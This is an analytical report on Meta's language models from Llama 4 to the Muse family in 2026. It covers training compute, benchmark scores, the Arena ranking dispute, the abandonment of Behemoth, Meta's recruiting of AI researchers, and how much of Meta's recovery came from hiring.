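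Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick during pretraining, training Maverick on both the actual next token in the text and the probabilities that Behemoth assigned to all possible next tokens. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone. Most of them took little extra computation to produce, because Meta could reuse work from Behemoth's own training.

Scout's main attraction was its context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Meta advertised 10 million tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3.1.

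The compute column below uses the six-operations rule. The token counts for Scout and Maverick come from Meta's model card, as reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, and the Llama 3.1 count comes from Patel and colleagues. Meta gave no separate count for Behemoth, so its estimate assumes one pass through a data mixture that Meta put at more than 30 trillion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Context (tokens) | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
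|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 128,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 10 million | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 1 million | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | over 30 trillion | not disclosed | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

### How much compute Llama 4 used

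The two released models, Scout and Maverick, took about a ninth and a sixteenth as much compute as their predecessor, Llama 3.1 405B. The chip time on the model card supports these estimates. Meta reports 5.0 million H100-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, so each chip would have performed about 227 and 262 trillion useful operations a second, or 23% and 26% of the H100's usual rated speed. Those rates are low but plausible. The 32,000 chips that Meta used for Behemoth could have trained both models in under ten days.

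Behemoth took more compute to train, but only 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reports that each chip achieved 390 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 32,000 chips would need 48 days to train the model. Meta called the speed high utilization. It is 39% of the H100's usual rating, but only 20% of the chip's rating for the less precise number format Meta used to train Behemoth.

Llama 4 was therefore a poor test of what a very large training run can do. The estimate for Behemoth could be too low, since Patel and colleagues believe it needed several times as many tokens as Llama 3.1. But even at 60 trillion tokens, Behemoth would have used 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a quarter of Grok 3's total.

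The 32,000 chips were about 5% of the fleet Meta reportedly had by that summer. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* noticed the gap at the time and thought Meta should have had more than 100,000 H100s for the run.

Much of the rest was used for Facebook and Instagram, where AI chips run the systems that choose posts and advertisements. As Patel and colleagues point out, Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending supported this core business. According to *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wanted servers that suited both recommendation systems and language models.

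Meta's researchers competed for chips even though the company had one of the largest chip fleets in the world. The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025) reported an interview in which Tian Yuandong, a former research director at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, said that limited computing resources had caused conflicts inside the group.

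Still, Meta's result was poor for the compute it did use. If Behemoth was trained on the whole data mixture, the three Llama 4 models together took about 18 times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3. Maverick alone took about a third less than DeepSeek-V3, but it would have been weaker without Behemoth as its teacher.

### Claims and test results

Meta said Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and matched DeepSeek-V3 in reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. It also said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

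Maverick was a clear improvement on Llama 3.1 405B. The model card compares them both before post-training (the base models) and after it.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, base model | 61.6% | 58.2% | 62.9% |
| MATH, base model | 53.5% | 50.3% | 61.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, finished model | 73.4% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, finished model | 49.0% | 57.2% | 69.8% |
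| LiveCodeBench (programming), finished model | 27.7% | 32.8% | 43.4% |

The largest gains on the knowledge tests appeared only after post-training. As a base model, Maverick was barely ahead on MMLU-Pro, though it was much cheaper to run. Scout scored slightly lower on programming than Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller model from the previous generation that scored 33.3%.

Artificial Analysis largely confirmed that Maverick was competitive with ordinary chat models. It first scored Maverick at 49 and Scout at 36 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for an updated DeepSeek-V3, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Artificial Analysis then found that its software had been rejecting correct answers that began with "The best answer is", and it raised Maverick's score to 50 and Scout's to 43.

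Long texts were a much bigger problem. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether models can follow a plot, including what each character knows at a given point. With 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Meta advertised a limit of 10 million tokens for Scout but had trained it on texts of up to 256,000. It supported the 10 million figure mainly with tests of whether Scout could find a given passage and predict the next token in long stretches of code. A model can do both without understanding how the parts of a long story relate to each other.

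Meta also released Llama 4 without a reasoning model, although OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI already had one. Meta claimed the best results for Behemoth only among models that do not reason step by step. Zuckerberg promised news of a Llama 4 Reasoning model within a month, according to Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*.

### The ranking dispute

In its launch announcement, Meta reported a score of 1,417 for Maverick on Arena (then called LMArena), which put it in second place. Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version" but did not explain how that version differed from the one people could download. Users soon noticed that the public model gave different and often worse answers.

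Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons that users had voted on. Meta's entry wrote longer answers than other models, with more formatting and many emoticons. Meta's entry dropped from second place to fifth once Arena corrected for length and formatting. Arena then tested the version Meta had released, which came 32nd. The fall was smaller than the rankings suggest, because many models had nearly equal scores and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ranked below some older models. But Meta's critics were right that the company had advertised one model with another model's score.

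Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and it changed its rules as a result. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that the old rules had not expressly forbidden customized models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. Zuckerberg later admitted that Meta had optimized the entry for the leaderboard, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025).

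Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that had not finished setting up the models.

As he was leaving Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times in Heikkilä's interview *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This supports the complaint about the Arena entry and extends it to other tests. It does not contradict Al-Dahle, because choosing a version that scores well is different from training on the answers. LeCun may have been speaking secondhand. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that, by his own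 account, he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

### What happened to Behemoth

Meta planned to release Behemoth in April 2025, in time for its first conference for AI developers. It moved the internal target to June and then to the fall or later. Dow Jones, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported the delays and said that engineers were struggling to improve the model and worried that it would not live up to Meta's public statements. Some employees questioned whether it was enough of an advance to release. A Meta spokesman declined to comment.

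Meta never released the model. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, an entry on his personal website, that the company abandoned it because it performed poorly. Meta does not seem to have announced a cancellation, and its *Llama 4* page still offers Scout and Maverick.

### Technical explanations

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give the most detailed technical account. They present it as their own belief and name no sources, so it deserves about as much trust as a well-informed anonymous report. Meta's documents support some of the background but do not confirm the main claims.

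Patel and colleagues think Meta made a mistake by using chunked attention in Behemoth. Attention relates each token to the ones before it, and in its standard form the computation quadruples when the text doubles in length. Chunked attention cuts the text into blocks and relates tokens only to others in the same block. For a text of 64,000 tokens in blocks of 8,000, this reduces the computation to an eighth. But only a few layers, which still cover the whole text, relate the first token of each block to anything before it. A reasoning model writes out long chains of steps, and it may lose track of them at the block boundaries. Patel and colleagues say Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed the fault.

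Meta's announcement confirms that Llama 4 combined different kinds of attention layers to handle long texts. The Fiction.live results are also consistent with a design problem, but they come from the smaller models and could have other causes, such as too little training on long stories.

Expert routing, the method for matching tokens with experts, is the next item in the SemiAnalysis account. Usually a small part of the model, the router, picks the best experts for each token. Popular experts can then receive too many tokens while others learn too little. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens instead:

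tokens per expert = experts per token × tokens in the batch / number of experts

If each token goes to one expert, a batch of 128,000 tokens split among 16 experts gives each expert 8,000 tokens, and the chips share the work evenly. The difficulty comes when people use the model, because it then writes one token at a time and the experts have very few tokens to choose from, unlike in training.

Developers who train this way usually switch to the ordinary method before they finish. Patel and colleagues believe Meta switched partway through Behemoth's run, and that the result was worse than if it had used the ordinary method throughout. Meta's description of Maverick fits the ordinary method, but Meta has not described a switch.

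According to the same account, Meta switched its data midway through the run from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own crawler. The new source was potentially better, but the team had trouble removing junk and duplicates at that scale. This claim also has no named source. Meta's documents show only that the data mixture was more than twice as large as Llama 3's and included public posts from Facebook and Instagram.

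The evidence on post-training is better because some of it comes from Meta. Meta found that too much fine-tuning on example answers left a model less able to explore during reinforcement learning, which hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics, so it discarded more than half of the examples for Maverick and 95% for Behemoth. It also had to rebuild its reinforcement learning software for a model of Behemoth's size. Meta presented these changes as successes, but they also show it was still working out basic parts of its method when rivals had already released reasoning models. Patel and colleagues judged in July 2025 that Meta was "very far behind" in reinforcement learning and internal testing.

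### People, teams and deadlines

Dow Jones found that 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper had left Meta. At least one of them, Gautier Izacard, went to Microsoft AI, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that Meta lost its know-how when these authors left. Dow Jones also reports that a different team developed every Llama model after the first generation, including Llama 3.1. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, announced her resignation in the week of the Llama 4 release (Fortune, 2025), too late to affect the models.

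Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has given a more convincing explanation on the record. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that an AI developer needs some people to build the current model, others to improve it step by step, and others to look for entirely new methods. He said Meta had put everything into Llama 3, including ideas meant for later models, and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When work on Llama 4 began, Meta was behind on reasoning and mixture-of-experts models.

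Bosworth had an interest in blaming the old organization, since he was also promoting the new one. But he was admitting a failure of management, and the public record supports him on both points. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts family and had no reasoning model at launch. OpenAI spent only a small share of its R&D budget on final training runs, which suggests that this kind of exploratory work is also expensive at the leading developers. If Bosworth is right, Meta was experienced, but in building the previous kind of model.

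Accounts of how the teams worked together are harder to reconcile. LeCun says researchers had many new ideas, but the product-oriented group building Llama chose only what was "safe and proved". Patel and colleagues describe almost the opposite. They say the team put new design choices into the model without testing each one separately, and no leader decided between competing research directions. Both accounts could be partly right, because mixture-of-experts models were well proven at DeepSeek but still new to Meta. LeCun's view also reflects a long-standing disagreement over language models, which he regards as a dead end on the way to superhuman intelligence.

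Evidence of deadline pressure comes from both named and anonymous sources. LeCun says that Zuckerberg pushed the generative AI group to work faster and that communication broke down as a result. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions an earlier report that Meta had delayed the launch several times because the models missed its technical targets. The delays suggest that Meta did not simply rush out an unfinished product, although a team that keeps missing its targets has a strong reason to enter the version of its model most likely to score well in a public ranking.

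Unnamed sources told Dow Jones that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for Behemoth's lack of progress. LeCun said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Meta split the group in two in May 2025 (Axios, *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, 2025), and within weeks Zuckerberg was recruiting a new team from outside.

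## Meta's hiring campaign and the Muse models, June 2025 to December 2026

By June 2025 Meta had more chips than almost any other AI developer, but its new family of models had disappointed users. Zuckerberg responded by recruiting people who had built reasoning models at OpenAI and Google for a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On April 8, 2026, the laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, which ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index. This is some of the best evidence that a company can return to the frontier by hiring, although Meta's spending on computing power also rose steeply in the same months, so the result can't be attributed to the new staff alone.

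### The Scale AI deal

The largest purchase in Meta's hiring campaign was a stake in Scale AI, which pays people to write, label and grade the examples that other companies use to train models. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, without voting rights. That price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and took charge of the new laboratory.

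Meta could have ordered data from Scale as an ordinary customer. Scale lost business after the deal, because Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their orders once a competitor owned half the company. Much of what Meta paid, beyond what the shares are still worth, therefore looks like the price of hiring Wang and a few colleagues.

Wang, then 28, had never led the training of a frontier model. But he knew a lot about the kinds of data the leading developers wanted, because several had bought it from Scale, though its contracts presumably limited what he could share. LeCun, who reported to Wang before leaving Meta, told the Financial Times that Wang learned fast but had no research experience.

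### The recruits and their pay

Zuckerberg named 11 new researchers and engineers in a memo dated June 30, 2025, which Wired and other outlets obtained. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice AI startup. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to run AI products.

The recruits had experience in areas where Meta was weak. Llama 4 had come out without a reasoning model, and several of the OpenAI recruits had built such models. Trapit Bansal had worked on the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu had worked on o3. Jack Rae had led pretraining work for Google's Gemini models and reasoning work for Gemini 2.5. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, became the laboratory's chief scientist in July. Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers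 by the time it paused recruiting in late August, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Meta's pay offers became famous, but people disputed almost every figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Bosworth told Meta employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in leadership roles could get such terms. Lucas Beyer, who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, called the story that he had received a $100 million bonus "fake news". When Wired reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, a Meta spokesman replied that the press was misrepresenting the size and structure of the packages.

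The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, who co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. The Wall Street Journal reported that the package could be worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's shares did exceptionally well. Meta called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta in October 2025.

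Altman had an interest in making departing colleagues look greedy, and Meta had an interest in keeping the next candidate from asking for $100 million. Meta disputed these figures but didn't publish its own. The evidence supports little more than Kahn's statement that packages reportedly reached the hundreds of millions once equity was included.

Even the disputed figures are small next to Meta's spending on infrastructure. Meta plans capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, according to daily.dev's summary of an article from The Next Web. Fifty recruits at $100 million each would cost $5 billion, or 4% of the midpoint of that range, and Meta would normally spread the payments over several years. If the recruits made a single year's investment 5% more productive, the gain would exceed their cost.

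### Departures and layoffs

Wired reported in August 2025 that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its older AI groups, including FAIR, but spared the unit where most of the expensive recruits worked. Wang told employees that a smaller organization would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Tian, the research director who had described the fights over chips, was among those laid off. LeCun announced in November that he would leave to found a company, and later predicted that more people would leave. Because Meta removed much of its old organization while bringing in the new one, either change could have improved its models.

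Zuckerberg reorganized again in March 2026, while Muse Spark was still in development, by setting up an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba. Saba, a vice president from Meta's virtual-reality division, reports to Bosworth rather than Wang. Kahn notes that many people took this as a hedge against Wang's longer-term research. The group was meant to supply the models with better data. Weiss (2026) writes in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that some employees saw the collection work as mind-numbing.

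Meta kept both hiring and losing experienced people. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported in August that Meta had recruited Metz, who had left Thinking Machines for OpenAI earlier that year. Two weeks later, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. He had stayed about 11 months, on a package that The Wall Street Journal had described as lasting at least six years.

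### What a recruit may lawfully bring

California law helped Meta hire this quickly. The state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops a person from practicing a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 this has also covered non-compete clauses that employees signed in other states. A researcher can resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Meta on Monday. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where courts enforced non-compete clauses.

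English law is stricter, which matters because DeepMind is based in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was using non-compete clauses of up to a year for some of its staff there. In a field where a latecomer may be only two or three months behind, much of what a researcher knew about current methods would be out of date after a year.

Trade-secret law applies throughout the United States and protects information rather than restricting where people can work. Information counts as a trade secret if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors do not know it. A developer's unpublished code, data mixture, run settings and experimental results can all qualify, but a researcher's general skill does not. Under the federal statute of 2016, a court may not bar someone from a new job merely because of what she knows. California's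 courts have refused to assume that someone who takes a similar job will inevitably disclose secrets.

Trade secret law is easiest to enforce when someone copies files. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 of them from Google's self-driving car project before founding a company that Uber bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. The law is much harder to enforce when people use what they remember. A recruit might know that her old employer spent a month on a promising training method and found that it failed at large scale. That result may legally be a secret, but if she only argues against trying the method at Meta, nobody outside the discussion is likely to find out.

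No law protects a team's routines in this way, but a recruit can bring those only if enough of her old colleagues come too.

### Evidence from analysts and surgeons

Nobody has measured how well AI researchers perform after changing employers. The best-known study of this question in another profession is *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda. It followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996, defining stars as analysts whom money managers had voted into *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual rankings. The study compared the later rankings of stars who changed banks with those of stars who stayed.

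The stars who moved did worse immediately and were still doing worse five years later. In a 2004 article on the same data, Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria estimated the average decline at about 20% and found that 36% of the hired stars left their new bank within three years.

The decline was largest for analysts who moved alone or joined a bank with weaker research capabilities. Those who moved between equally capable banks recovered after about two years. Analysts who brought colleagues with them or joined a stronger bank showed no significant decline.

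Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano found something similar in a 2006 study of about 200 heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom operated at more than one hospital. As a surgeon did more operations at one hospital, fewer of their patients there died, but their patients at other hospitals did no better. In the analyst study, people who changed jobs may have differed from those who stayed. The surgeon study avoids this problem by comparing the same surgeon at different hospitals, so the difference probably came from familiarity with the local team and equipment.

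Both studies suggest that Meta should have expected some loss when it hired individuals. But its recruits had several of the advantages that protected analysts. Many came in groups from the same employer, and Meta had a great deal of computing power. It had little experience with reasoning models in 2025, however, so it is hard to say whether they joined a stronger or weaker employer than the one they left.

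The analysts in the study also did a different kind of work from the researchers Meta was hiring. Analysts publish reports under their own names and are ranked partly on fame and client relationships, whereas a language model is built by hundreds of people. A researcher who became 20% less productive after leaving OpenAI could also still be extremely valuable to a company where nobody else knows how to do her job.

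### Muse Spark, April 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports a score of 52 for the model on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, in tests Meta let the company run before release. Only three models scored higher, which VentureBeat lists as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both at 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.

Artificial Analysis compared this with a score of 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and VentureBeat concluded that Meta had nearly tripled its performance. The improvement was very large, but Maverick had first scored 50 on an easier version of the index, so "tripled" has no clear meaning.

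Meta reached 52 points only two to three months after the leaders. No model scored above 50 when version 4.0 came into use in January, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* cautions that Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, that the public could not yet use.

After the Llama 4 dispute, people had good reason to distrust Meta's benchmark figures. This time, independent tests mostly matched Meta's results. On MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, Meta reported 80.4% and Artificial Analysis measured 80.5%. The largest gap among the tests VentureBeat compares was on Humanity's Last Exam, where Meta reported 42.8% and Artificial Analysis measured 39.9%.

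Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model and, unlike the Llama models, was not open-weight. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as a first step toward larger models. Kahn explains that Meta planned to test its design and training method on a small, fast model before spending more on a big one. The Llama 4 team, by contrast, had put untested design choices straight into a very large training run, according to SemiAnalysis.

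### The rebuilt training system

Wang credited a rebuild of Meta's infrastructure, model architecture and the software that prepares training data. "Nine months ago we rebuilt our ai stack from scratch," he wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat.

Meta's most specific claim is that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Developers usually establish such a figure by training a series of small models, plotting performance against compute, and reading off how much compute the new method needs to match the old model. Maverick's pretraining took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the new method would need less than 2.2 × 10²³. At 40% utilization, the 32,000 chips Meta used for Behemoth could complete that training in about five hours.

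This claim is about the compute needed to match Maverick. Meta has not disclosed how much it used for Muse Spark, which is a far better model and may well have needed more.

A tenfold gain in a year is impressive, though some of it came from progress available to everyone. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The remaining factor of three or more could reflect unusually good work by the new team, mistakes in the old method, or both. Maverick is in one respect hard to beat on efficiency, because its compute figure excludes the compute used to train Behemoth, its teacher model.

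Meta also claimed that its reinforcement learning now produced "smooth, predictable gains". At large scale this kind of training is often unstable, and scores can stall or collapse after weeks of expensive work. If a developer can predict the gain from more compute, it can judge whether a longer run is worth paying for. Meta reported steady improvement on its training tasks and on a separate set the model had never seen. It also reported that the model became more reliable while still varying its attempts at a problem, which matters because a model that always tries the same approach stops discovering better ones.

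Later releases support this claim. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) states that the open release of Muse Spark 1.2 has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's team wrote the post for PyTorch, a software project that much of the industry uses to train models. Version 1.3's four-point gain on the Intelligence Index must therefore have come from later stages of training. Meta released the two versions less than a month apart, although work on them probably overlapped.

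Another technique made the model cheaper to run. Reasoning models tend to improve by writing longer and longer chains of steps, so Meta subtracted a penalty for length during reinforcement learning:

reward = score for the answer − penalty × number of reasoning tokens

With an illustrative penalty of 0.01 points per thousand tokens, a correct answer worth 1 point would earn 0.80 after 20,000 tokens of reasoning and 0.95 after 5,000. Meta observed that the model's reasoning first grew longer, then became more compressed under the penalty, and finally lengthened again to solve harder problems. Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark needed 58 million output tokens to complete the index, about as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro but far fewer than GPT-5.4 (120 million) and Claude Opus 4.6 (157 million). VentureBeat attributes the tenfold gain over Maverick to this saving, but that figure concerns training,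 while the penalty mainly reduces the compute needed to answer.

### Weakness in coding and long tasks

Muse Spark was much better at answering questions than at completing tasks. On GDPval-AA, which tests models on realistic office tasks using software tools, it scored 1,427, compared with 1,648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1,676 for GPT-5.4. If the scores work like chess ratings, graders would prefer Muse Spark's work to GPT-5.4's about 19% of the time. Muse Spark did beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 1,320 despite tying for first on the index.

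The model was closer to its rivals at repairing existing software. It solved 77.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of this skill, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8%. Its worst result was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which Grok 4 had once set a record. Meta's model scored 42.5%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored above 76%.

Meta admitted Muse Spark's weaknesses in coding and long tasks when it released the model. Those weaknesses lowered its score further when Artificial Analysis changed the index in June to emphasize agentic work. Muse Spark fell from 52 to 43 and GPT-5.4 from 57 to 51, which widened GPT-5.4's lead from five points to eight.

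### From Muse Spark 1.1 to Muse Wonder

Meta released three more versions of Muse Spark by early September. In the table, "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. The last column gives the best score of any publicly available model on the same version of the index.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Index version | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | 52 | 4.0 | 57 |
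| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | July 9 | 51 | 4.1 | 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | August 5 | 54 | 4.1 | 61 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | September 2 | 61 | 4.1.1 | 66 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 12 | 56 | 4.3 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | October 12 | 44 | 5 | 58 |

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that this version gained eight points over the original, mainly in science, coding and knowledge. It still trailed in office work and only just matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March, so Meta reached that level at least four months after OpenAI. The original Muse Spark had come closer to the frontier, partly because version 4.0 of the index gave less weight to the skills the model lacked.

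Meta caught up on office work with its next release. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), Meta's score on a revised GDPval-AA rose by 260 points to 1,631, the fifth-best result at the time. This tied Meta with SpaceXAI for third place among American developers.

In September Meta caught up with OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the public version of the model a score of 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6. A version with more reasoning, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62, and only Anthropic models scored higher. Claude Fable 5 had reached 62 on June 9, so Meta was just under three months behind. xAI had come within a point of Fable 5 three weeks before Meta did.

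Muse Spark 1.3 was also cheap, at $0.55 per task in the index, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.94 for Grok 4.6. Meta can charge low prices more easily than developers that depend on selling access to their models, because it earns most of its money from advertising. In July, Zuckerberg had described strong models "at very low cost" as the company's aim.

The two Muse Wonder models, both larger than Muse Spark, followed in October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the company trained them at Prometheus, a data center of about a gigawatt. At the 1.7 kilowatts per H100 used earlier for Colossus, a gigawatt would power nearly 600,000 of those chips, but Meta has not disclosed how much of the site it used for these models.

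*Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported a score of 56 for Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of the two, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5. Chen writes for a small news site, but the figure fits with the ranking later that month of a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came fourth, three points behind the leader. In September the best Anthropic or OpenAI model had scored 53 on that version, so Meta's lag had shrunk to a few weeks.

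Meta's position looked much worse two weeks later, on October 27, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index. The new version added tests of coding and scientific work and gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. If Artificial Analysis ran the full index on Muse Wonder Full, that model scored at most 50. GPT-6 Astra, which Muse Wonder Full had earlier beaten by three points, now scored 57. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44.

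One possible explanation is that Meta had tuned its models to the older, more public tests. Another is that version 5 gives half its weight to coding and science, where Anthropic and OpenAI may be stronger. Muse Wonder Full still had the best result on one of the nine tests, which involves working with PDF documents.

Meta had itself examined whether its scores would carry over to new work. It plotted each model's results on tasks it had targeted in post-training against results on tasks it had not, and found that Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. Meta attributed this to the larger base model. This is compatible with the fall in rank, since Meta compared Muse Wonder Full only with its own earlier model. But it suggests that the smaller Muse Spark models' scores on targeted tasks somewhat overstated how well they did other work.

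### Small and open-weight models

Meta also returned to open-weight models, which it had given up with Muse Spark. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that fits on one H100, under a license that allows almost any commercial use. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 points, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick on the same version of its index. Maverick has 13 times as many parameters, though it uses only 17 billion of them for each token. Muse Glimmer scored below the human baseline on long office tasks, and it often gave wrong answers when it should have declined to answer.

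On October 15, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) introduced a much larger model, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, and its license restricts commercial use. Chinese developers still led among open-weight models, with the two highest scores on version 5 of the index.

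Muse Ember, the latest Muse model, came out on November 9 and is designed to be cheap. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that it matched Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at about a third of the cost per task. Muse Ember had the weakest factual knowledge of the comparable models, but it made few false statements because it declined to answer 64% of the knowledge questions.

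### How much of the recovery came from hiring

Llama 4's failure supports the case for hiring, because Meta already had a huge number of chips in 2025 and its old team had not used them to build a leading model. The new team worked on the same kinds of problems that its members had solved elsewhere, and Meta improved most in reasoning and reinforcement learning, where it had been weakest.

The size of Muse Spark Open strengthens this case. It has 42 billion active parameters, so pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reported for Behemoth, would have taken about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta has not disclosed the actual number of tokens, but Meta would have needed more than 140 trillion to match the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Unless it used that many, Meta caught up with OpenAI in September 2026 using a base model that took less compute to pretrain than Llama 3.1 405B,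 which it had released two years earlier.

That calculation leaves out reinforcement learning and experiments, which may have used much more. Meta's spending matters a great deal for both. Its capital expenditure was about $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, and its plan for 2026 was roughly three times the 2024 level. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs had the equivalent of about a million H100s in December 2025, while Behemoth had trained on 32,000. Not all of that million went to training, but the new researchers almost certainly had far more room for experiments than the Llama team.

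Some of the knowledge they needed was also public, including DeepSeek's method for training reasoning models. xAI had built reasoning models without Meta's recruits. The old Llama team might have released a good reasoning model by 2026 if it had kept its staff and received the same chips. It would also have had to solve its management problems, and Bosworth's account of the empty research pipeline suggests this would have taken time.

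In Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, published in August, a Meta employee described the company as still behind the leading laboratories in model performance and development. The index also showed a gap, with Muse Spark 1.2 six or seven points behind the best public model at the time. Axios pointed out that the leaders had stronger models they had not released, so public rankings understate their advantage.

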